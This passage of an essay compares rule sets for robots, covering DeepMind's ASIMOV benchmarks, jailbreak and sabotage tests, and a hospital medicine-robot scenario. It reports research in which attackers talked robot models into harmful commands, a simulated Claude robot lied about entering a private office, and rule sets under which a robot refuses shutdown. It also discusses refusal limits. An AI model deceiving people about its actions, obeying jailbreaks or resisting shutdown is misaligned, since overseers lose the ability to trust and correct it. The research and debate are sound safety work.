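The test is the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of scenes with instructions. Besides the edited pictures and the injuries, it includes a set of dilemmas, such as an AI that must make as many paper clips as possible and is not allowed to refuse a request. The model must judge whether each instruction is undesirable or, if it has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Its score is the share of its answers that agree with people's. The test sets contain 2,273 instructions, of which people labelled 1,140.

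Each constitution went through the test twice. In the second run, the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still to follow its constitution strictly. This imitates a robot whose underlying model has gone wrong, and it shows how much of the good behaviour comes from the rules. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions in this way, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

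| Constitution | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| Nine principles from Anthropic | 86.4 | 69.8 | 78.1 |
| 128 rules from pictures | 85.6 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |

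In the normal run, the choice of rules made little difference. The best generated constitution in the table beat no constitution by about four points and Asimov's laws by less than three. "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3%. Sermanet and colleagues accept that such results may reflect the model more than the rules. They also point out that the model without a constitution was at a disadvantage because it had to answer a vaguer question.

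The headline figure of 84.3% therefore comes mostly from the swapped run. Specific rules help in that run because following them takes no moral judgement. For example, a robot can detect that it has left a fenced area regardless of how it defines good and evil. But the swapped run is a mild test of sabotage, because the robot is still reminded to keep strictly to its constitution, which someone who had taken it over would be unlikely to do.

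The highest-scoring constitution is almost 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. It slows the robot down, and few people would read it, which undermines one of the main arguments for written rules. The science fiction list scores two points lower but is 24 times shorter.

Asimov's laws do surprisingly well, given that they are only 370 characters long and he wrote them to generate plots. Auto-amending made them worse, although it raised the scores of most generated lists. The test may also have favored the generated rules, since many of its questions came from the same process as the rules. Sermanet and colleagues kept the scenes for testing separate from the scenes for writing rules, and rules generated from pictures helped on the injury questions too, which is better evidence that generated rules work. On those questions, Gemini scored 89.7% without a constitution,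 87.6% with Asimov's laws and 94.7% with six generated rules. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored 90.6%, 92.0% and 93.2%. That part of the test had only 319 injury instructions, so a gap of five points is 16 questions at most.

They also tested the rules as a second check on a robot that an attacker has already fooled. Other researchers had shown that they could talk the models controlling several robots into harmful commands every time. Sermanet and colleagues took seven such commands for a self-driving car, including hitting a pedestrian and driving off a bridge, and had a separate model judge each one from the camera images. With Asimov's four laws, it classified five of the seven correctly (71.4%), and after five amendments it classified all seven correctly. But it also classified all seven correctly with no constitution when its prompt told it to reason first and warned it against tricks.

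Google DeepMind's researchers left out attacks in which the robot had only text to go on. If an attacker tells such a robot that a parcel holds a cake when it holds a bomb, no constitution will help. Asimov's robots likewise served poisoned milk because they did not know it was poisoned.

### What the generated rules do with orders

Like the AutoRT rules, the generated constitutions base refusals on what an order would do. A list of 64 rules generated from pictures requires the robot to "follow instructions carefully", to ask when an instruction is unclear and to put people's safety before its own goals. The science fiction list goes further and rules out harmful orders "even when such orders come from an authority figure". Rank still matters in the picture rules, which require a robot to consult its human supervisors when a task is unfamiliar.

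The robot can also explain a refusal, which Asimov's laws never required. When Gemini was told to leave a kitchen with the stove still on while a customer waited, it answered that this would be a fire hazard, cited the rule it would break and proposed turning the stove off first. The explanation lets the person who gave the order see what to change, and a supervisor can check whether the rule makes sense.

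In a live video test, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues count this as a moral judgement on which people differ. Another generated rule forbids touching door handles "without adult supervision". They left such rules in view to show that different places need different rules, since a hospital might want that one and an office would delete it. They also argue that a robot needs common sense to apply any rule, and that a constitution can't replace it.

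### Later tests and the Gemini Robotics models

In March 2025 the company also published *Gemini Robotics*, which introduced two models. One turns images and instructions into movement, and the other, Gemini Robotics-ER (short for "embodied reasoning"), reasons about the scene. They divide the work roughly as AutoRT did. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card*, for a version that runs on the robot itself, recommends leaving semantic safety to the reasoning model and using conventional controllers to manage collisions and force.

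*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which tests whether models can judge the risk of injury, spot danger developing in a video, and respect a particular robot's physical limits, such as its reach and how much force it may use. As *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, summarizes the main finding, every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke such limits in at least 30% of cases. The models also did worse with images and video than with text. The DeepMind researchers got the best results by training a model to reason before it answers, but they treated closing the remaining gaps as necessary for meeting industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508. Even the lowest grade in that standard requires a safety function that works on demand to fail less than one time in ten.

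Those models are more than a year old, and DeepMind has reported progress with each release since. In April 2026 it said that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was 10% better at detecting injury risks in videos, according to Blockchain News' *Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Safety Breakthrough*. On 30 July, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced the successor to ER 1.6 and a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person to step in when it is unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new model beat ER 1.6 and other companies' models at following safety instructions and at noticing people nearby. The new model stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and let the robot resume once the area was clear.

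In November, DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which tests whether people can trick a robot's model into unsafe behaviour. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) gives Google's score for Gemini 4 Argon as 99.5%. If that is a rate per attempt, one attempt in 200 still works, which is very good protection against casual misuse but less so against someone who can keep trying.

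### Judging a scene and acting in one

In the original ASIMOV questions, the model judges a scene it is given, but a robot in a kitchen has to notice the hazard itself while doing something else, and then stop in time. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgement don't show whether a model understands the hazards around it and makes safe decisions. Its benchmark includes 540 tasks that require longer sequences of actions.

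The clearest evidence of a gap between written answers and robot behavior comes from another company's models. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in writing, but in the simulation they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates don't predict ordinary use. But both tests used the same models and situations, and good written scores were a poor guide to what the robot would do.

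AI systems have done no better with real robot arms. In September 2026 the group Robocurve let three AI systems control pairs of robot arms and repeatedly told them to do five plainly dangerous tasks. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* that the systems explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and that 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. Older simulations gave similar results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes a test with 8,100 hazardous instructions, arranged by Asimov's three laws, in which even models that perceived the scene well refused almost nothing.

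None of these tests measures DeepMind's constitutions, and a rule in the prompt might have prevented some of the failures, as AutoRT's filter suggests. But a rule about knives and toddlers doesn't help if the robot hasn't detected the toddler. Timing also matters. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 is 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Stopping that late could make a full cup of hot coffee overflow.

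ASIMOV-Agentic is a partial answer, because it tests the reasoning model's use of tools as well as its judgments. DeepMind's other answer, as with AutoRT, is to use several layers of protection so that no single one has to be perfect. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares these layers to slices of Swiss cheese. It also warns that stopping when people come near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

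### Who writes the rules

DeepMind wrote AutoRT's rules and designed both the process that generates new ones and the benchmark used to grade them. It also tests its own models on that benchmark. People who will live or work beside the robots had no part in drafting the rules, though human votes determined the correct answers to many of the benchmark's questions.

Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend any one constitution because laws and customs vary by place, and they describe theirs as research material that is unsuitable for uses that need a safety guarantee. They favor written rules because people can read, edit and reject them, which nobody can do with the numbers inside a model. They want people to review every constitution before a robot uses it, and they suggest that those affected could vote on which actions are desirable. Voters at a factory might well disagree with voters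 at a hospital. They leave the review and voting to whoever deploys the robot.

That shifts control of the rules from the developer to the operator. If a hospital edits the constitution, it can add a rule that keeps the robot out of patients' rooms at night, or delete one that makes it ask for consent. A patient can read the edited version if the hospital shows it to her. Sermanet and colleagues worry about tampering by outsiders, and suggest regularly comparing a robot's copy with an official version on a trusted server. They also sketch but have not built a separate "safety brain" that would check every command before the robot moves, much like the AI guardians that Oren and Amitai Etzioni proposed. Neither precaution would stop an operator who is entitled to change the official version.

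*ARC* calls the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it checks a model under test conditions but doesn't certify a complete robot or determine what a given robot is allowed to do at a given site.

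## How the rule sets handle the same four orders

The rule sets differ so much in wording that the easiest way to compare them is on a single case. Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards in a locked drawer. It can hold a conversation and make phone calls. Before it opens the drawer, it reads a staff badge and then the patient's wristband, to check that the medicine is for that person. One evening it receives four orders:

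- A visitor tells it to open the drawer.
- The duty nurse, whose badge it has read, tells it to skip the wristband check because her patient needs the medicine urgently.
- A manager tells it to phone patients who have gone home and pose as a human nurse, because they talk more freely to a nurse.
- A technician tells it to shut down halfway through a delivery.

No rule set mentions a medicine drawer, so the table contains inferences, some of them arguable. The executives' row is based mostly on Etzioni's rules, because most of the other executives' principles are too general to settle any of these orders.

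| Rule set | Visitor: open the drawer | Nurse: skip the check | Manager: pose as a nurse | Technician: shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | Robot obeys unless it expects harm | Harm possible either way; no rule for weighing it | Robot obeys unless deceiving people counts as harm | Robot refuses if the patient would suffer |
| Murphy and Woods | Robot refuses because of the visitor's role | Robot obeys, or asks for a superior's confirmation | Hospital may not deploy it this way | Robot stops once someone can take over |
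| British principles | Designer fits a secure lock | No rule; the designer's choice settles it | Designer and hospital refuse | Off-switch suggested; no rule on timing |
| Executives | Hospital's legal duties settle it | Hospital's legal duties settle it | Etzioni's disclosure rule forbids it | Etzioni's off switch stops it |
| Asilomar | Robot must be secure; no rule on who may open it | Nurse and hospital can both claim the choice | No disclosure rule | Robot stops; no rule on who may order it |
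| European Parliament | Designer fits a lock; no ranking of users | Nurse has no right to a function nobody designed | Manager may not order it; designer should prevent it | Kill switch, if design objectives allow one |
| Balkin, Pasquale and Turner | No direct rule; hospital owes loyalty to the patient | Nurse's professional judgement prevails | Pasquale forbids it; staff refuse | Turner requires a kill switch |
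| Russell | Robot probably refuses, given what others want | Robot estimates the risk, then obeys or asks | Robot probably refuses | Robot usually stops if it is unsure of its plan |
| Robot constitutions | Depends on the rules the hospital adds | Robot keeps to the written rule | Depends on the rules the hospital adds | Emergency stop works whatever the model decides |

### The visitor and the lock

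Under most of the rule sets, the robot would keep the drawer shut, but some are more reliable than others. Asimov's robot would open the drawer if it saw no danger in doing so, for instance because the drawer held only bandages. The pharmacy's earlier instruction to keep the drawer locked would not prevent this, since that is also just an order from a human being. The foundational rules that Google DeepMind's researchers gave their office robots have the same weakness until somebody adds a rule about the drawer. Murphy and Woods's robot refuses to open the drawer regardless of its contents, because opening it is not part of a visitor's role, though the robot should still answer the visitor politely.

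The British drafters and the European Parliament would leave this to the designer, who can solve it with a lock that opens only for a staff badge. So would Asilomar's safety principle, reproduced in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018), under which AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". Rules for people work better here than a robot's judgement, because a lock doesn't have to know what a drug does or who counts as a visitor, and no one can persuade it to open. A visitor can tell a robot that makes its own decisions that he is a doctor and has left his badge upstairs.

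### The nurse and the wristband

The rule sets disagree most about the nurse's order, because refusing it can also kill someone. If the robot skips the check, the medicine may go to the wrong patient, but if it insists on checking, the right patient may get the medicine too late. Asimov's First Law forbids both harms and has no rule for comparing them.

Under Murphy and Woods's laws, the robot obeys if the nurse's role lets her waive the check. Otherwise it asks her to get a superior's confirmation, which may take longer than the check. Their deployment law therefore matters more here than their role law, because a hospital that meets the highest professional standards will have decided before the robot's first delivery what happens when a nurse cannot wait.

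The European charter leads to a stricter result. Users can expect a robot to do what its makers explicitly designed it to do, so if they designed no way to bypass the check, the nurse isn't entitled to one. A written constitution has a similar effect. If the hospital's rule requires a wristband, the robot follows it, and the nurse can't change the prompt from the bedside.

Russell's robot would treat her order as evidence. Suppose that, compared with doing the check, getting the medicine quickly to the right patient is worth 1 and giving it to the wrong patient is worth −100. If the chance of a mix-up is *p*, skipping the check is worth (1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 1 − 101*p*, on average, which is positive only while *p* is below about 1%. A nurse who has looked after this patient all evening could easily bring the chance below that. A relief nurse who has just arrived on the ward might not, so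 the robot could treat two people of equal rank differently, which a list of roles would not do. But the nurse cannot know in advance what it will decide, and in an emergency she needs to know.

Pasquale would give the decision to the nurse because she can lose her licence. In a real case in December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee used the override on an electronic medicine cabinet, took out a drug that paralyses muscles instead of a sedative, and gave it to a patient, who died. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. The court held a person responsible, as the British principles require, but prosecutors did not charge the hospital, which had installed the cabinet and allowed overrides.

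The override should stay, because some patients can't wait. A better robot would read out the names of the drug and the patient, ask the nurse to confirm both, open the drawer and record what happened. That takes a few seconds and leaves the decision with her. Murphy and Woods's rules come closest to this, since their robot would ask for confirmation, and they also wanted robots to carry recorders.

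### The manager's phone calls

The manager's order separates the sets that contain a disclosure rule from those that don't. Etzioni's rules and the British transparency principle require the robot to be open about being a machine. Under the European charter, designers should make robots identifiable as robots when they deal with people. Pasquale would still object if the robot said it was a robot and then imitated a nurse's concern.

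Asimov's robot would make the calls unless it counted deception as harm. The Asilomar principles have no disclosure rule. Their nearest provision says AI should be compatible with human dignity, which might be enough to forbid the calls. In *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that discussion of dignity in AI guidelines includes a demand that people know when they are dealing with an AI. But only someone who already believed the calls were wrong would infer from the word "dignity" that the caller must disclose it is an AI.

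Keay, whose own rules for robots include truthfulness, gives a very similar example. She thinks a robot can mislead by using a human voice as if a real person were listening, and that it may fail to explain that a conversation can have many listeners, in other places and at other times. A patient who believes she is talking to a nurse will also assume that only a nurse can hear her, so the manager's order deceives her about who receives her medical information as well as who is speaking.

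Murphy and Woods have no disclosure rule, but their deployment law requires the highest legal and professional standards. Many jurisdictions reserve the title of registered nurse for people with a licence, so their law would bar deploying a robot that claims the title there. Etzioni's rule that AI must obey the laws that apply to its operator would also forbid the claim in those places.

A robot constitution could contain a rule against impersonation, but a manager who can edit the constitution can delete the rule before giving the order.

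### The technician and the unfinished delivery

Most of the sets favour stopping the robot, and several call for a switch to do so. They differ on how a patient waiting for the medicine affects this. Asimov's robot must not let a human come to harm through inaction, so if the drawer holds insulin that somebody needs within the hour, it has to refuse the technician and carry on. It cannot refuse for its own sake, because Asimov put self-preservation last. Read literally, AutoRT's rules would allow that, because they rank self-protection above obedience, although the emergency stop would still work.

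Russell's robot normally lets the technician switch it off, because his decision is evidence about whether its plan is good. That evidence is weaker if he doesn't know about the insulin. As with Garber and colleagues' file-deleting assistant, the remedy is for the robot to tell him what it knows, which here takes one sentence naming the drug, the patient and the deadline.

The technician may also know something the robot doesn't, such as that a wheel bearing is overheating or that someone has broken into the robot's software. Murphy and Woods, borrowing an idea from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, described robots as literal-minded because they cannot tell whether their model of the world matches the world they are in. A robot that stops only when it agrees is therefore least likely to stop when its model is wrong, which is when the technician needs it to.

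Murphy and Woods's transfer law is the only one that deals with the medicine itself. It requires a smooth transfer of control, so a person has to take over the delivery. But the wording could also let the robot keep going until somebody is ready. It would be safer for the robot to immediately stop and send the ward its location and the contents of the drawer, so that a nurse with a key can fetch the insulin. This only works if the hospital keeps a key on the ward, which no rule about the robot's behaviour can ensure.

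### Who declines, and which human wins

Five of the eight replacements leave refusal essentially to people: the British principles, the executives' lists, the Asilomar principles, the European charter and the legal scholars' laws. A designer refuses to build the feature, an engineer to write the phone script, or a professional to go along with the order.

The other three also have the robot refuse, but for different reasons. Murphy and Woods's robot declines because of who is speaking, Russell's because the order is poor evidence of what people want, and a robot with a constitution because a written rule forbids the action. Suppose a thief steals the nurse's badge and asks for the drawer. Murphy and Woods's role law fails because the robot identifies the thief as a nurse. Russell's robot might notice that this nurse has walked past her patient towards the exit and infer that something is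 wrong. The constitution still stops the thief if it forbids opening the drawer away from the patient's bed, but that rule would also stop a real nurse who needed the medicine in the corridor.

The sets are even less helpful when two people whom the robot has good reason to obey disagree. If the pharmacist tells the robot to keep the drawer shut and the nurse tells it to open the drawer, the British principles, the Asilomar list and the European charter give no way to rank the two orders. Etzioni's rule would help only if the law ranked them. Russell's robot has no reason to favour either person because of rank, and would try to do what is best for everybody. Under a constitution, whoever last edited the rules determines which order prevails.

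Only Murphy and Woods base an answer on people's roles, and even they leave the ranking to the hospital. Balkin's loyalty law would favor the patients over the manager, and Pasquale's complement law would favor a nurse who refused to make the calls herself.

None of them gives the patient much say over what the robot may do on the ward. A lesser-known list, also in Robohub's round-up, would give patients more say. In its draft principles of October 2017, the Future Society, a think tank, proposed that people codify the norms for delegating decisions to AI through "inclusive dialogue with civil society". Patients' groups could then have argued about the wristband check before the robot arrived.

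### What surveys of AI principles count

Surveys of far larger collections of AI principles than these eight cases have found a similar imbalance. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Accountability appeared in 97% of the documents and human control of technology in 69%. The human control theme mostly concerned keeping important decisions open to human review.

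Jobin and colleagues read 84 documents, including the British and Asilomar principles, the European Parliament's report and lists from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Responsibility appeared in 60 of them. Their 11 categories did not include human control. The nearest, freedom and autonomy, appeared in 34 documents and covered topics such as consent and choice. They filed Asilomar's non-subversion principle, which concerns what the people in control may do, under the avoidance of harm, along with safety and security.

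*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) examined 200 documents. Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI* lists the five principles the study found most often, with transparency first at 82.5% and accountability fifth at 67%. Human control is not on the list. A later review of reviews, *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), also found transparency at the top, along with privacy, while accountability, autonomy and responsibility were further down.

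The figures for accountability fall from 97% to 71% to 67%, but the teams' methods differ too much for this to show declining concern. Fjeld and colleagues chose a small set of prominent documents, the others sampled more widely, and each team defined its own categories. The comparison does suggest that authors agree more readily that somebody should be responsible than that a human should keep control.

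The documents also disagree about who is responsible. Jobin and colleagues found that they rarely defined responsibility and that they variously named developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry as the responsible party. Thirteen of the 84 didn't specify an audience, and 24 addressed the issuer's own members or staff. A hospital that collected all 84 would still have to work out which applied to its technician.

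None of these counts covers refusal directly. The closest thing Jobin and colleagues found was a few documents that mention a responsibility to blow the whistle on potential harm. They also reported that it remained unclear which principles should come first and how to resolve conflicts between them. The nurse's order involves such a conflict, between speed and safety for the same patient, and a count of documents that mention safety doesn't help her resolve it.

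Official texts have since moved towards oversight. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) analysed 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025. They coded six by hand and found that human oversight was among the main themes in two, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both from 2024. In the EU's later documents, the focus shifted from accountability to enforcement and compliance. This can help a patient because an inspector can check compliance, but Golpayegani and colleagues still found gaps in holding data providers and model developers accountable. The sample is small and mostly from the EU, so it is better evidence about EU policy than about policy worldwide.

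Oversight has become a legal duty, but who does what is still unsettled. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, describes the roles as unclear and the steps for carrying it out as opaque. In the hospital, the nurse, technician, manager and pharmacist could each claim to be the human in charge.

### Should the rules bind people or machines?

Two lists from 2017 in Robohub's round-up have ninth rules that are compatible, though they appear to take opposite sides. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wanted AI to follow the society's ethical guidelines just as its human members must, if AI is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, wanted to ban attributing responsibility to robots. For example, a hospital can require its robot never to impersonate a nurse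 and still take the blame when the robot does.

The best argument for rules that bind people is that people can be held responsible for what they do. A nurse can explain her decision and lose her licence, and a hospital can pay compensation. A robot can do neither, so if a rule binds only the robot, an injured patient has nobody to claim against and the hospital can argue that the robot should have refused the order. The Association for Computing Machinery's policy council rejected that excuse in January 2017, when it wrote that institutions should be held responsible for decisions made by the algorithms they use, even if nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reach them.

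People also control far more of the situation than the robot does, including whether there is a key on the ward, how many nurses work at night and whether the robot goes there at all. They choose every rule in a machine and can usually change it, so binding only the machine achieves little.

Another reason in 2009, according to Ohio State University, was that researchers were far from able to teach robots a moral code. That reason is weaker now because current language models often decline requests like the manager's.

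One argument for also binding the machine is that the people it replaced could refuse orders. If the manager had told twenty nurses to lie to patients on the phone, some would probably have refused, and one might have reported him. When he gives the order to a robot, no nurse can refuse, and one instruction reaches every patient on the list. A robot that won't claim to be human restores some of the resistance lost when the hospital automated the calls. Relying on an engineer to remember a code of ethics would also be rash, since a code made no difference in McNamara and colleagues' experiment.

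A rule in the machine restrains the manager only if he can't remove it. A constitution that the hospital can edit therefore won't restrain him, but a limit that the supplier trains into the model might. But then a company that has never seen the ward decides what the hospital's robot will refuse, which is close to what the Department of War feared from Anthropic. The least bad compromise is for suppliers to build in very few such limits and publish them before the sale, so that a hospital that objects can buy another robot. A law requiring the same limits of every supplier would be better still, at least for impersonation.

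Which limits belong on that short list should depend on how much harm a wrong refusal does. If the robot wrongly refuses to pose as a nurse, a patient hears that she is talking to a machine, and a real nurse can call her later. If it wrongly refuses to open the drawer, someone may die. Refusing to pose as a nurse is therefore a good candidate for a rule that the robot never breaks. With the drawer, the robot should be able to ask, warn and record, but an authorised person has to be able to overrule it.

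That solution requires an authorised person, who may not be nearby at three in the morning. Suppose a patient collapses while the only nurse is at the far end of the ward, and the visitor at his bedside shouts at the robot to open the drawer. Under the role law, the robot has reason to refuse the visitor. Rules that bind designers and operators affect the robot only through what those people did beforehand, so if nobody planned for this case, the drawer stays locked. Asimov's robot would open the drawer if it believed that the patient would otherwise come to harm. Russell's would weigh the chance of that harm against the chance that the visitor is lying or will give the wrong drug. Either robot could save the patient, but could also hand drugs to someone who lies convincingly.

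The robot's most useful response is to find a responsible person. It can sound an alarm, call the nurse and connect the visitor to a doctor who can see through the robot's camera and open the drawer remotely. This is a transfer of control in Murphy and Woods's sense. It works only if the hospital pays for someone to answer at three in the morning.

If nobody answers, the robot has to follow a choice that someone made earlier. The right choice can vary, as public defibrillators in Britain show. Some are in unlocked cabinets, because anyone can use one and a thief gains little. Others are locked, and the emergency operator gives the caller the code. A hospital could treat its drawers the same way, letting the robot release an adrenaline injector to anyone in an emergency but morphine only to someone with a badge. The robot would then act alone, but the hospital would be responsible for the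 rules on what it could release.
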